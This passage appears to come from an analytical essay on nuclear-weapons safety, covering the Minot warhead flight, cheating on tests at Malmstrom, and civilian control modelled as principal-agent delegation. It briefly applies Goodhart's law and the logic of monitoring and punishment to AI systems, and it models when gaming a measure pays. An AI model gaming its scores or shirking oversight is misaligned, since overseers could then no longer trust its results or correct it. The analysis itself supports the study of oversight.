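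Philip Selznick, Perrow's mentor, described a different process in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). The Tennessee Valley Authority was a federal corporation that built dams, sold electricity and tried to improve farming in a poor region. Its leaders promised to work through local institutions, partly on principle and partly because a new federal body needed allies. They delegated the farm program to the region's agricultural colleges, which had close ties to an organization of better-off farmers. The authority's own agricultural staff came to share these allies' aims, opposing other federal farm agencies and fighting a policy of keeping the land around the reservoirs publicly owned. Selznick called this arrangement co-optation, which means bringing outsiders into an organization's policymaking to avert a threat. The authority won local support for its electricity program but lost control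 of part of its policy. *Power Plays*, a later history of the authority's early years, puts more weight on open conflict and domination, so some of what Selznick saw as drift may have been the result of one side winning those conflicts.

People can also raise their score on a measure without improving the thing it measures. In a 1975 discussion of British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Goodhart's law is better known in a later wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. AI researchers now apply it to systems trained to raise a score.

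Writers often use "goal displacement" to cover sincere attachment to a rule, calculated gaming of a measure, and capture by an outside group, but the three respond differently when rewards change. An official who believes in a rule will keep following it without a reward. Someone gaming a measure will stop when it no longer counts. A captured unit will keep serving its ally as long as the alliance lasts, whatever headquarters rewards. Explaining a rule's purpose may help the believer, but someone gaming a measure usually understands its purpose already. The units Sagan describes as having their own aims could be doing any of the three.

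### Warheads on the wrong aircraft

On August 30, 2007, a B-52 bomber carrying twelve cruise missiles mistakenly flew six nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Crews at Minot were supposed to remove the warheads from all twelve missiles but removed them only from the six under one wing.

The *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, traced the mistake to paperwork. Staff at Minot had replaced one set of missiles on the transport plan with another, but the documents that crews used each day still listed the original set, which nobody had prepared. The Air Force's own inquiry, *Commander Directed Report of Investigation* (Raaberg, 2007), described a squadron that ignored its signed weekly schedule. Its members worked instead from informal slides made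 by a very junior airman, and they came to scheduling meetings with blank notebooks.

Four groups should then have caught the error by checking what was inside each missile: the crew that opened the storage building, the crew that towed the missiles, the aircraft's crew chief and the flight crew. None of them checked properly. The navigator, who was responsible for inspecting every missile, looked at only one, on the side of the aircraft without warheads. Raaberg found that the flight crew could not have armed or launched the missiles but could have dropped them in an emergency. UPI's *Lack of focus on U.S. nukes 'extreme'* (2008) reported Senator Carl Levin's complaint that for more than 36 hours nobody had noticed the warheads were missing.

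Merton's officials were too attached to their rules. The Defense Science Board found the opposite problem at Minot, where crews had dropped safeguards one by one to save time. The first check took about 45 minutes and was supposed to be finished before anything else happened, but the towing crew had got into the habit of hitching up the trailer during it. To mark missiles that carried no warheads, crews had once used placards on several sides and a ring of orange cones, but by 2007 they used one sheet of paper. Bomber units had also stopped signing for weapons by serial number at each handover.

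Moving the missiles on time had taken the place of knowing what was in them. The board conceded that the crews may have skipped the checks because they believed no nuclear weapons were involved. But the checks were meant to find out whether a missile had a warhead, so they were useless if crews did them only when they already expected one. Nobody seems to have gained anything except time, and no outside group had gotten the squadron to serve its interests.

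The board attributed the lapses to a decline in attention to nuclear weapons since the Cold War. A separate Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management, which Defense Secretary Robert Gates appointed in June 2008, also described an erosion of focus, expertise and discipline. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* objected that Gates's task force had gone from investigating a failure to promoting the nuclear mission. Gates had asked it to examine how the services controlled their weapons and to bolster confidence in the American deterrent. A group with both jobs has a reason to conclude that nuclear forces deserve more money and attention. The skipped checks are well documented regardless of what the reviewers wanted, but it is harder to verify that the low standing of the nuclear mission caused them.

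### Inspections that almost everyone passed

Inspectors had regularly examined each of the steps that failed at Minot. In a second study, the Defense Science Board's *Nuclear Weapons Inspections for the Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2008), the same panel found no inspection in which anyone had questioned the disappearance of signed handovers. Units passed 20 of the 21 inspections it reviewed from the eight months after the flight, when inspectors should have been most alert. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's inspectors, who took part alongside the services' own teams, thought five of the units should have failed, but the official ratings did not reflect their view.

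The inspections had also become easier. A readiness test sometimes required a unit to prepare only one aircraft. Larry Welch, the retired general who chaired the panel, told senators that the inspections had shrunk in scope until they no longer really demonstrated readiness, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*. Commanders could therefore receive satisfactory ratings without learning whether their units were ready.

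It isn't clear that anyone set out to inflate the ratings. The Air Force didn't formally train inspectors or require them to have particular qualifications. Its manuals had become vague enough that inspectors and units argued over what they meant. Some inspectors had orders to teach the units they were judging, which the board thought could produce "inappropriate empathy". Sympathy and confusion could account for most of the generous ratings. But the Air Force was also rating itself in the months after an embarrassing failure, when bad results would have been especially unwelcome.

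The Air Force responded by making inspections harder. Before one visit to the missile wing at Malmstrom, a senior general told inspectors to "look deeper, look harder, and look longer", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. About ninety officials found enough deficiencies to require a repeat test within ninety days. In *A year later* (Lowther, 2015), a former missile wing commander recalled that these exceptionally difficult inspections, with openly published results, came after years of staff cuts. Many officers told Lowther, who served on the team that later investigated Malmstrom, that tighter inspections without more people or money had helped motivate the cheating there.

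### Perfect scores at Malmstrom

Missile launch officers took three written tests a month on their weapons, procedures and launch codes. Each test had about thirty questions, and the passing score was 90 percent. In January 2014, the Air Force announced that officers at Malmstrom, the Montana base where others had tampered with their missiles in 1962, had been texting one another the answers.

The Air Force discovered the cheating by accident, when agents investigating illegal drugs searched some officers' phones. At a briefing published by the Defense Department (2014), General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear forces, said that the evidence of possible cheating ran from November 2011 to November 2013. Investigators implicated 100 officers. The main inquiry reviewed 88 cases and confirmed misconduct in 79, at a base with roughly 190 launch officers, according to Air &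 Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom*. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* reports that 71 of the 79 had sent or received test material, three had asked for it without getting it, and five had known about the cheating and kept quiet. Nine commanders lost their posts for poor oversight, and the head of the wing resigned.

Inspectors did not notice the cheating. In October 2013, while it was going on, they gave Malmstrom a perfect score, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The inspection was limited and would not necessarily have uncovered cheating on written tests. But a broader review by Welch that year also called the nuclear force "professional, disciplined, committed", according to PBS.

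Wilson and Lowther both said that the officers who cheated at Malmstrom did so to score 100 percent, not to pass. Commanders had come to expect perfect scores and sometimes used test scores as the only way to choose between candidates for promotion. A lieutenant at another base said in NPR's *To Stop Cheating, Nuclear Officers Ditch The Grades* (2014) that superiors would treat him as a "D student" if he scored 90. In April 2013, the Air Force sidelined nineteen launch officers at Minot after they received a poor but passing grade.

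The commanders fit Merton's account quite well. They had a reasonable standard of 90 percent but demanded 100, an excess like the surplus devotion Merton described in his comparison with a bridge. They seem to have sincerely believed that nuclear weapons required perfection. Wilson later called that expectation unrealistic, because the missile force relies on redundancy, standard procedures and teamwork to catch individual mistakes. He also thought that fear of failure had kept officers from finding their own weaknesses, so the demand for perfection made the tests less useful for training.

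The junior officers were gaming the measure, though many also saw themselves as helping friends. According to the Observer-Reporter's *Air Force nuclear test cheating related to flawed leadership*, investigators concluded that leaders had pressed for high scores "while tacitly condoning" ways of helping people who might fall short. In the investigators' survey, 60.2 percent of respondents agreed to some extent that their squadron's leaders knew about improper behavior. Instructors at the training base in California had led students to expect help on tests. The investigators found no commander who knew about the texting, but an officer could easily have concluded that commanders cared about the score and did not want to know how people got it.

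Wilson said that his investigators had found no evidence of cheating at the other two missile bases, and that there would probably have been no scandal without the four officers at the center of the texting. Reporters at the briefing doubted this, with reason. Agents had searched phones at Malmstrom, whereas at the other bases the Air Force had mainly asked crew members whether they knew of anything that could disqualify them from duty. Former officers had less to lose by being candid. NPR interviewed eight, whose service together spanned several decades, for *Ex-Missile Crew Members Say Cheating Is Part Of The Culture* (2014), and all but one admitted to some kind of cheating. The sample is small, and those willing to talk may not be typical, but their accounts suggest that the practice was older than both the text messages and the tougher inspections after 2007. The inspections may have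 made the cheating worse but probably did not start it.

### When cheating pays

Officers who knew their jobs might still cheat if their commanders expected perfect scores, because even an expert is very unlikely to get a perfect score honestly every time. Suppose an officer has a 99 percent chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others. On a thirty-question test with a passing score of 27, she will pass 99.98 percent of the time but get a perfect score only 74 percent of the time (0.99³⁰). If she takes three tests a month, she has a 99 percent chance of passing every test for a year but only about one chance in 52,000 of getting a perfect score on all of them.

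Whether she gains by cheating depends on the stakes. Let *q* be her honest chance of a perfect score and *f* her honest chance of failing. A perfect score is worth *B* to her career, a failure costs her *F*, and getting caught costs her *L*, with a probability of *d* on each test. If cheating guarantees a perfect score, it pays when

(1 − *q*)*B* + *fF* > *dL*.

Suppose that failing and getting caught would each hurt her twenty times as much as a perfect score would help her. She then gains by cheating whenever *d* is lower than (1 − *q*)/20 + *f*. If commanders care only whether she passes, *B* is zero, and she gains by cheating only when *d* is lower than *f*. The table compares her with a weaker colleague who has a 97 percent chance of answering each question correctly.

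| | Stronger officer (99%) | Weaker officer (97%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing honestly | 99.98% | 98.8% |
| Chance of an honest perfect score | 74% | 40% |
| If scores decide promotion, cheating pays when the chance of getting caught is below | 1.3% | 4.2% |
| If only passing counts, cheating pays when the chance of getting caught is below | 0.02% | 1.2% |

The stakes are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Pass/fail grading removes nearly all of the stronger officer's reason to cheat, but her cheating was never the danger, since she knew the material. The weaker officer keeps more than a quarter of his incentive, and his cheating matters more for safety because it hides what he doesn't know. Both kinds of officer probably existed. Wilson's claim that nobody needed the answers describes the stronger officer, but Edward Warren, a former launch officer at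 the Wyoming base, told NPR that he had checked junior officers' work to make sure they "didn't fail".

The incentive to cheat also grows as cheating spreads, because an honest 97 percent looks like a problem when most of a squadron reports perfect scores. If everyone scores 100, commanders cannot use the test to decide whom to promote or retrain. The chance of getting caught must also have seemed low, since the texting apparently went on for two years before an unrelated drug investigation exposed it.

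### What the Air Force changed

The Air Force stopped recording individual scores in 2014 and recorded only whether an officer had passed. By early 2015, according to Lowther, it had replaced the monthly tests with an extra session in a launch simulator, where crews could make mistakes without losing their qualification for duty. It also shifted $160 million to the missile force and funded 1,102 more positions in its nuclear command.

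Simulator performance now counted for more in promotions, so some of the pressure probably moved to the simulator. Wilson had already complained that sessions meant for training had turned into evaluations. Still, a simulator test is much closer to the real job than a written test, and it is harder to cheat in front of an instructor. The former officers who admitted cheating on written tests told NPR that crews performed well in the simulator without help.

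Two wider Pentagon reviews in 2014, one internal and one led by Welch and a retired admiral, examined the nuclear forces of both the Air Force and the Navy. Lowther writes that, like the Air Force's own studies, they found systemic problems such as poor training and too few people. Many of their recommendations had appeared in reports over the previous decade, which is a reason to doubt that agreeing with a recommendation changes much. Lowther was still impressed by the speed of reform, and reported that the Air Force had carried out, or was carrying out, 98 percent of the recommendations from one of its programs. That figure is also a measure, and leaders can raise it without changing how a squadron treats someone who scores 90. Some experienced officers told him they feared that a new commander would move the money and people elsewhere.

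### The case for strict measures

Strict rules also prevent errors, and the Minot case is the best evidence. The warheads were discovered because a crew at Barksdale followed the proper procedure and looked inside the missiles. If any of the four groups at Minot had done the same, the warheads would have stayed in North Dakota. The Defense Science Board wanted stricter and more detailed rules. It accepted that telling people what to do but not how may be useful in many fields, but considered this inappropriate for nuclear weapons. It also recommended bringing back signed handovers for bomber weapons. The Air Force had never stopped using signed handovers for the warheads on its land-based missiles.

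Demanding tests can also reveal real weaknesses. MacDonald (2014), in *U.S. ICBM Force*, recounts that in the summer of 2013 a security team at Malmstrom failed an exercise that required it to respond to the simulated capture of a missile silo. An easier exercise would have raised the team's grade but misled its commanders about its abilities. Merton also saw a benefit in rules. He thought that the discipline that makes officials rigid in unusual cases makes an organization efficient in ordinary ones, and most work with nuclear weapons is ordinary.

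The two cases involved different kinds of strictness. Checking a missile for a warhead directly shows whether one is there, and a crew gains nothing by doing it better than its colleagues. A written test measures readiness only indirectly, and careers at Malmstrom depended on exceeding the standard. Strictness therefore seems safest when following a rule directly serves its purpose and nobody competes over it. People also have to know what the rule requires. The checklists at Minot required crews to "verify" what each missile carried, but some of the people the board interviewed had not understood that this meant looking.

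## Civilian control as a problem of delegation

Commanders of the launch officers who cheated at Malmstrom could see their test scores but not how much they knew. Presidents and defense secretaries have much the same trouble with the armed forces as a whole. They decide what the forces are for, but they have to rely on officers who do nearly all the work, know far more about the weapons, and may want something different. Civilian control is therefore a problem of delegation as well as obedience.

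### Why civilians and officers weigh the dilemma differently

The political scientist Peter Feaver coined the phrase "always/never dilemma". Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces a passage near the end of *The Limits of Safety* in which Sagan took up the phrase. Sagan wrote that political leaders, by demanding both "always" and "never", had asked the nuclear commands "to do the impossible". He thought the commands had done worse than people knew, but better than anyone should have expected.

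Nobody wants a missile to fail to launch in a war or to detonate by accident, but people worry more about the failure that their own job exposes them to. The Air Force trains a missile crew to launch, so a missile that does not launch in a war is a failure at the crew's job. An accidental detonation would be a disaster for the crew too, but also for many people who had no part in the decision to keep the missile ready, and a president has to answer to them.

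Sagan (2001), in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, gave other reasons to expect officers and civilians to differ. Officers are more likely than civilians to think that war is inevitable in the long run, partly because of who joins the armed forces and partly because of training. They tend to prefer offensive plans, which let them choose the moment and force the enemy to improvise. They also think less about politics at home and abroad, or about who would govern a defeated country. Sagan was explaining why officers favored preventive war, an attack on a rival before it grows stronger. But someone who expects a war will also worry more that a weapon will fail than that it is too easy to use.

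Evidence from the early Cold War supports him. The Truman administration considered and rejected a preventive war after the first Soviet nuclear test. In September 1950, the general who ran the Air University told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week, and he lost his post. In 1954 the Air Force chief of staff, Nathan Twining, was still recommending an attack. President Eisenhower refused, largely because he expected even a successful nuclear strike to lead to a long conventional war. He also feared that victory would leave the United States with a dictatorship. Eisenhower had spent most of his career in the army, which suggests that the office a person holds matters at least as much as temperament or training.

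### Assertive and delegative control

*Guarding the Guardians* (Feaver, 1992), a history of civilian control of American nuclear weapons, distinguished two ways of managing the dilemma. Under assertive control, which favors "never", civilian leaders deny officers the ability to use the weapons for as long as possible, for instance by keeping custody of the weapons or the codes that unlock them. Under delegative control, which favors "always", they give officers the means to use the weapons, and sometimes the authority, and trust them to wait for the right circumstances. According to War on the Rocks, an online defense journal, countries have alternated between the two depending on how urgently they thought they might have to respond.

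The United States began with assertive control. A 1946 law put nuclear weapons under the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, over the objections of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who said civilian custody threatened readiness. Civilian custody soon became hard to take seriously. By 1950, according to Schlosser, the commission had eleven employees at one storage site in Texas, where the military had five hundred people. In 1959 the armed forces gained custody of all the hydrogen bombs stored at their own bases. That December, Eisenhower agreed to let senior commanders decide to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach the president.

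President Kennedy's advisers thought this delegation risked an unauthorized launch and urged him to end it. Blair writes that Kennedy worried that overruling a revered general would hurt his standing at the Pentagon, so he neither renewed Eisenhower's letters of authority nor revoked them. Although Kennedy had left the question open, General Thomas Power, who ran Strategic Air Command during the Cuban missile crisis, had no doubt that he could still order a launch if he lost contact with the president.

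Sagan reports that the United States and the Soviet Union eventually adopted assertive control. When he wrote in 2001, India and Pakistan were at opposite extremes. India's civilians had kept the armed forces out of almost every decision about nuclear weapons, while Pakistan's army ran the nuclear program even when a civilian was prime minister. Benazir Bhutto said nobody consulted her before the army ordered the assembly of Pakistan's first weapon during a 1990 crisis over Kashmir.

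India's experience suggests a limit to assertive control. In late 1986 its army began an exercise called Brasstacks near the Pakistani border, with about 250,000 troops and live ammunition. Pakistan feared an invasion and mobilized. Many scholars treat the crisis as a misunderstanding, but an Indian general who commanded troops in it later wrote that the exercise was a plan to start a war, and that Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi did not know. A military associate of Krishnaswami Sundarji, the army chief, said Sundarji hoped to provoke Pakistan and then destroy its nuclear program. These accounts are colleagues' recollections, and the evidence about Sundarji's motives is open to dispute. If they are accurate, tight civilian control of nuclear weapons did not stop an officer from creating a situation in which someone might use them.

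### Working and shirking

Feaver (1996), in *The Civil-military Problematique*, described the general problem as how to have a military strong enough to do anything civilians ask, yet subordinate enough to do only what they authorize. In his 2003 book *Armed Servants*, he tried to solve it with principal-agent theory. In this theory, civilians choose how closely to monitor the armed forces. Officers then choose whether to work, meaning to do what the civilians want, or to shirk.

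Shirking in this sense need not involve laziness. In *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense*, Wood (2026) mentions that the Air Force was once ordered to plan bombing that would slow a Soviet advance across Europe. It planned attacks on targets inside the Soviet Union instead, because it preferred that kind of war. In a more serious case that Blair describes, presidents wanted the option of sparing Soviet cities, but Strategic Air Command's planners assigned so many weapons to targets in the suburbs that the option meant little. Civilians could not easily find this out. Until Caspar Weinberger insisted in the 1980s, those responsible for nuclear war plans could not examine the book of options that the president's aide carried.

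*Agency Theory*, an assessment of Feaver's model published by the South African institute ACCORD, explains that civilians want the armed forces to protect them from enemies, and also want to make the important decisions themselves, including which matters to leave to officers. An officer who disobeys and gets a better result has still shirked, because in a democracy civilians "have the right to be wrong". Officers want policies that do not waste their lives and that give them overwhelming strength in battle. They also want honor and as much autonomy as they can get.

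Because officers value autonomy, close monitoring burdens them and a promise to monitor less rewards them. Civilians can start with gentle methods, such as selecting reliable people. They can also wait for what Feaver calls "fire alarms", complaints from interested outsiders such as journalists or a rival service. Regular inspections and audits, which he calls "police patrols", are more intrusive. Civilians can also take back authority they delegated. Nuclear forces use all of these methods, and a coded lock takes the last one furthest. The lock makes one kind of disobedience much harder, although civilians still cannot use it to check whether a crew is obeying.

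### When it pays to obey

The simplest version of the model has a single condition. An officer complies when

*dP* > *G*,

where *d* is the chance that civilians will detect shirking, *P* is what the punishment would cost the officer, and *G* is what he gains by shirking. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the gain is worth 2 and the punishment would cost him 10. Then 10*d* must be greater than 2, so civilians have to detect shirking more than 20 percent of the time.

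This condition assumes that punishment is automatic once civilians detect shirking, as most principal-agent theory does. Feaver's main addition was to drop that assumption. If civilians punish only a fraction *s* of the shirking they detect, the condition becomes *dsP* > *G*. Honor can be included as a loss *H* that the officer feels whether or not anyone catches him, which gives *dsP* > *G* − *H*. The table shows how the example changes when one number changes at a time.

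| Change to the illustrative example | Detection rate needed for compliance |
|---|---|
| None | More than 20% |
| The gain from shirking doubles, to 4 | More than 40% |
| Civilians punish half of what they detect | More than 40% |
| Civilians punish a tenth of what they detect | No rate is high enough |
| Disobeying costs the officer 1 in honor | More than 10% |
| Disobeying costs the officer 3 in honor | No monitoring needed |

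Adding inspectors can therefore be useless if nobody acts on what they find, and unnecessary if officers would be ashamed to disobey. The condition also assumes that the agent expects punishment and wants to avoid it, an assumption that is reasonable for officers but disputed for AI systems.

Feaver used the model to explain why American officers mostly worked rather than shirked during the Cold War, even though they and civilians wanted very different things. According to Owens's summary in *Civilian Rumsfeld* (2003), civilians could monitor officers fairly easily, and officers expected punishment because Harry Truman, an unpopular president, had fired Douglas MacArthur, a popular hero, for insubordination during the Korean War. In the 1990s, the two groups' preferences moved even further apart and officers did not expect Bill Clinton to punish them, so shirking increased in the form of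 leaks and foot-dragging.

Scholars have since studied the decision to punish as a separate subject. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) compares MacArthur's case with that of Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who helped defeat Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. Truman fired MacArthur, but Clinton did not fire Powell. Wood points out that the public usually thinks well of the armed forces, so quarreling with their leaders hurts a president politically. Officers can also appeal to Congress, a second principal that may reward conduct the president wants to punish.

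Nobody can observe *d*, *P* or *G* directly, so it is easy to choose values that make the model fit what happened. Owens inadvertently illustrates this risk when he reports Feaver's view that civilians monitored the armed forces intrusively in the 1990s, then writes a few paragraphs later that there was "practically no civilian oversight" under Clinton. The model can explain shirking under either account, by weak punishment in the first and weak detection in the second. It is more useful when records show what civilians knew and what they did about it, as some of the nuclear records do.

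Large organizations also make monitoring harder because disobedience compounds from level to level. Wood borrows an example from the economist Gordon Tullock, who imagined a hierarchy of ten levels in which people obey 90 percent of their orders. Only about 35 percent of the leader's wishes (0.9¹⁰) would survive to the bottom. Launch procedures exist largely to prevent this. With 99.9 percent obedience at each level, about 99 percent of orders would get through. But the constant drills that prepare crews for launch orders have no equivalent for an instruction to replace an old bomb.

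### Codes for the Minuteman

In the early 1960s the weapons laboratories, the White House and a congressional committee wanted coded locks, or permissive action links, on American weapons stationed with NATO allies. Many officers saw no need for them. After Jack Howard of Sandia demonstrated a prototype, he remembered being told that it was an interesting solution to a problem the military did not have. The Joint Chiefs doubted that any one device could improve both safety and readiness. They had some reason for concern, since the batteries in early locks could run down without warning, and then nobody could unlock the weapon.

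For almost twenty years, Strategic Air Command resisted locks inside its bombs that would stay active on alert. According to Blair, bombs in storage did have active locks, so a thief could not have used a stolen bomb. When crews loaded the bombs onto alert aircraft, they set those locks to zero and relied on a coded switch that controlled the bomb bay.

The dispute over whether the launch code for Minuteman missiles was once eight zeros is harder to resolve. Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, maintained that it was from 1962 to 1977, so anyone in a launch center would have known it. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, told Blair he had believed that the locks on the missiles were working. The House Armed Services Committee eventually asked the Pentagon about the code. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'*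 (2014) quotes the Pentagon's reply that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile.

Blair had some direct knowledge, because he was a launch officer during the disputed period. He served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974, according to a National Park Service biography. A technical manual that took effect in June 1973 also instructed crews to keep the code switches at 00000000 under normal conditions. This establishes that the panel showed zeros, but they might have been only the resting position of the dials and not the code.

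The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. In his 2014 review of Schlosser's book, Blair wrote that crews needed no unlock code to launch before 1977. If so, the Pentagon could truthfully deny that a code of zeros had ever enabled a missile, because nothing had to be unlocked. The sentence Nextgov quotes denies the eight zeros but does not address whether crews needed a secret code at all, which is what matters for civilian control.

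If Strategic Air Command knew that McNamara wanted working locks and let him believe he had them, that would be shirking, and Feaver's condition easily accounts for it. The command gained missiles that did not depend on receiving a code in wartime. A civilian would have had to visit a launch center and understand what the switches did to detect the deception, and McNamara apparently learned the truth only decades after he left office. But he may never have given a clear order about these missiles, or he may have misunderstood something accurate that officers told him. The officers who tampered with their missiles at Malmstrom in 1962 broke a definite rule, but it is unclear which rule, if any, Strategic Air Command broke here.

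Even a working lock protects mainly against launches before the president has authorized any use of nuclear weapons. War on the Rocks argues that the danger of an unauthorized launch is greater after a first limited strike, when commanders need flexibility to fight and the president most needs to restrain them.

### Old warheads on alert

Coded locks guard against unauthorized use, but they do little to prevent an accidental detonation in a fire or plane crash. In 1968 the government adopted the numerical limits on the probability of accidental detonation that American designers still use. Many weapons already in service did not meet them, and the last of these came off alert in 1990.

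Earlier requirements often put the chance of an accidental detonation at one in a million without specifying what the figure applied to. Bill Stevens, who became the first head of Sandia's nuclear safety department in 1968, noticed that if it applied to each weapon, the risk for a stockpile of ten thousand was about one in a hundred. A group under his colleague Stan Spray then burned and crushed weapon parts to see how they failed. A charred circuit board could start to conduct electricity, and solder that was supposed to melt and break a circuit could flow back and reconnect it. By 1972 Sandia had worked out the stronglinks and weaklinks that now keep such failures from detonating a weapon.

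Robert Peurifoy, who became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973, was frightened by the accident reports he read. He and his superior, Glenn Fowler, wanted the government to refit or retire the older weapons. Sandia's other managers were indifferent or opposed. Some thought a refit would imply that Sandia had made mistakes, and others wanted to spend the money on new designs. An Atomic Energy Commission general listened to a briefing in April 1974 and did nothing. Fowler then put the warning in a letter, which caused an uproar in Washington because, in Peurifoy's words, "plausible deniability had been destroyed". Officials responded mainly by commissioning studies. According to Schlosser, Peurifoy also learned that the armed services had stopped telling him about accidents.

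Peurifoy refused to approve any new bomb or warhead without the safety devices, and the first bomb with them entered service in 1976. He observed that the Air Force supported such devices as long as it did not have to modify aircraft, give crews extra work or spend its own money. The Air Force seems to have objected to giving up the things a military service values most, rather than to safety itself.

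Refitting the old weapons would have meant less of all of these. In 1979 the Pentagon agreed to refit some of them if this did not interfere with buying new ones. Work on one widely used bomb, the Mark 28, began in 1984 and stopped a year later when the money ran out. In September 1980, before that work began, a B-52 carrying twelve nuclear missiles caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota. The wind happened to blow the flames away from the missiles. The director of the Livermore weapons laboratory later told senators that with a different wind, the result could have been worse than Chernobyl.

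The armed forces had respectable arguments for waiting to refit old weapons for safety. In the 1960s a Livermore safety mechanism worked so badly in a submarine warhead that the Navy lost almost all confidence in the weapon and had to replace every one. The government's budget office estimated that refitting the two most common Air Force bombs would cost $360 million, and many of the old weapons were due for replacement anyway. Serious accidents had also become rare after bombers stopped flying on airborne alert in 1968. The old bombs were still unsafe in a fire, but a reasonable officer could have decided to spend the money elsewhere.

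The campaign succeeded when it reached someone powerful and worried. In 1988 a review led by Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer and White House official, criticized the safety of the SRAM-A, a short-range missile. Strategic Air Command still kept about a thousand of them on alert bombers. Moe briefed officers and civilians at the Pentagon without effect. The following spring, Senator John Glenn visited Sandia, heard Peurifoy for half an hour and asked what Energy Secretary James Watkins thought. Watkins did not know about the problem, so Glenn told him. According to Moe, Watkins worried first that an accident would embarrass the president.

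Getting the missiles off alert still took more than a year. Watkins raised the matter with Defense Secretary Dick Cheney, whose department began another study. Defense officials delayed a report to President Bush for over three months because it mentioned the missile's problems. Congress held hearings in May 1990, and *The Washington Post* published a series of articles. Cheney took the missiles off alert in June and made the decision permanent in December. That same month, a panel of physicists appointed by the House Armed Services Committee reported that serious problems had gone unattended even though people had known about them for at least a decade.

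Feaver's basic condition explains this case poorly, because the problem was detected years before the weapons came off alert. By mid-1985 Sandia's engineers had given about 245 briefings to some 2,200 people, roughly 800 of them from outside the laboratory. Feaver's addition about punishment explains the case better. The engineers served as a fire alarm for sixteen years, but the people who heard it either lacked authority over the weapons or did not want to use it. An even simpler explanation is that until 1990 no one with that authority had told the Air Force to give up the missile, so keeping it was not shirking. In either case, the fault lay more with the principals than with the agent.

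By 1990 the Cold War was ending and the older weapons were close to retirement, so the Air Force had less to lose by giving them up. Moe thought that resistance had been much heavier in the 1970s, when there were far more weapons to fix. The hearings and press coverage probably determined the month in which Cheney acted, but they might not have persuaded a defense secretary to act ten years earlier.

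The dispute was not simply between cautious civilians and reckless officers, since Peurifoy said that his major disagreements were with Sandia's senior management and the civilian agencies above it. He was also willing to go around the people he worked for. When Strategic Air Command finally accepted locks inside its bombs, its aircraft needed new control boxes, which Sandia would make. Peurifoy quietly arranged for the boxes to include the signal generator that the modern safety devices required. Feaver argued that a republic is better off with "foolish working" than with "enlightened shirking". Peurifoy's action comes close to enlightened shirking and is hard to regret, but Strategic Air Command's planners presumably also thought that they knew better than their principals.

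### Huntington's case for professional norms

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that civilians should rely on the professionalism of officers instead of watching them closely. He proposed a bargain, which he called objective control, in which civilians leave military matters to the officer corps, and the corps stays out of politics and carries out the wishes of any legitimate government. He thought civilians who interfered would get a less effective force and might lose wars.

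*Agency Theory* suggests that Huntington's argument may be circular. If a professional officer is by definition one who obeys civilians, then professionalism cannot explain why officers obey. Huntington's theory could avoid this problem by treating autonomy as the reward for obedience, but it would then be a version of Feaver's. Feaver also objected that civilians intruded into military affairs throughout the Cold War and the United States prevailed anyway.

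However, Feaver conceded to Huntington that the power to punish depends on "the willingness of the military to be punished". Truman could not have removed MacArthur by force, but an order was enough because other officers accepted that a president may fire a general. Monitoring and punishment work only where that norm already exists, so the condition *dsP* > *G* describes bargaining within a relationship that the norm makes possible. *Agency Theory* argues that countries without the norm can get help from outside, as when the African Union excluded Mauritania after a coup in 2005, but admits that the coup stood.

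The Minuteman dispute gives Huntington some further support. If Blair is right, crews did not need a secret code to launch for about fifteen years. The two-person rule and the other crews in the squadron still constrained them, but two crews acting together could have overcome much of that. No one is known to have tried. This doesn't prove that professional norms were the reason, since few people would want to start a nuclear war under any system, but the locks can explain little of the restraint.

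Norms are less helpful when they favor one side of the always/never dilemma. *Principled Agents* (2017), an article from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, adds culture to Feaver's model and argues that each service interprets unclear policy according to its own beliefs. An officer whose service prizes readiness may frustrate a president's intentions while believing he is loyally carrying them out. More professionalism would not correct him, because he is already doing well by his profession's standards.

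Huntington's bargain also requires a line between military and political matters, which is very hard to draw for nuclear weapons. A lock on a missile affects how quickly a crew can fire, which sounds like a military question, but also who can start a nuclear war, which is clearly a political one. Huntington would have officers and civilians each keep to their own side of the line, but here they disagree about where it is. Feaver's answer is clearer because he gives civilians the right to decide which decisions to leave to officers.

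Wood thinks that neither close oversight nor trust in the services' expertise has worked well. Since 1947 the United States has repeatedly added staff and officials to supervise the service chiefs, who still ignore advice they dislike and defend their own budgets. He recommends giving the services overlapping tasks so that civilians can compare results. This might help with nuclear safety, because a service with a worse record would find it harder to claim that its accidents were unavoidable. But services compete on whatever their principals reward. During the early Cold War, rivalry for nuclear missions led them to seek more weapons. A record of few accidents would have gained them little unless a president or a congressional committee had asked to see it.

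## Why extra checks can fail when the checkers have interests

Wood's proposal to give the armed services overlapping tasks relies on redundancy, as does the two-person rule, and the Berkeley group had admired redundancy on aircraft carriers. Sagan was more doubtful. After the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, officials and expert witnesses wanted more guards at American nuclear plants and weapons sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, a 2004 article, Sagan warned that hiring more guards was the simplest and most tempting response and that it could leave the sites less secure. Leaders also had a political reason to choose it, because after a disaster they need to show that they are doing something, even when nobody is sure what went wrong.

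Sagan described three ways an extra safeguard can backfire. It can introduce a common-mode failure. It can make people less careful because they expect a colleague to make up for it, which he called social shirking. Or it can make people feel protected enough to take bigger risks, which he called overcompensation.

### A bomber above the radar

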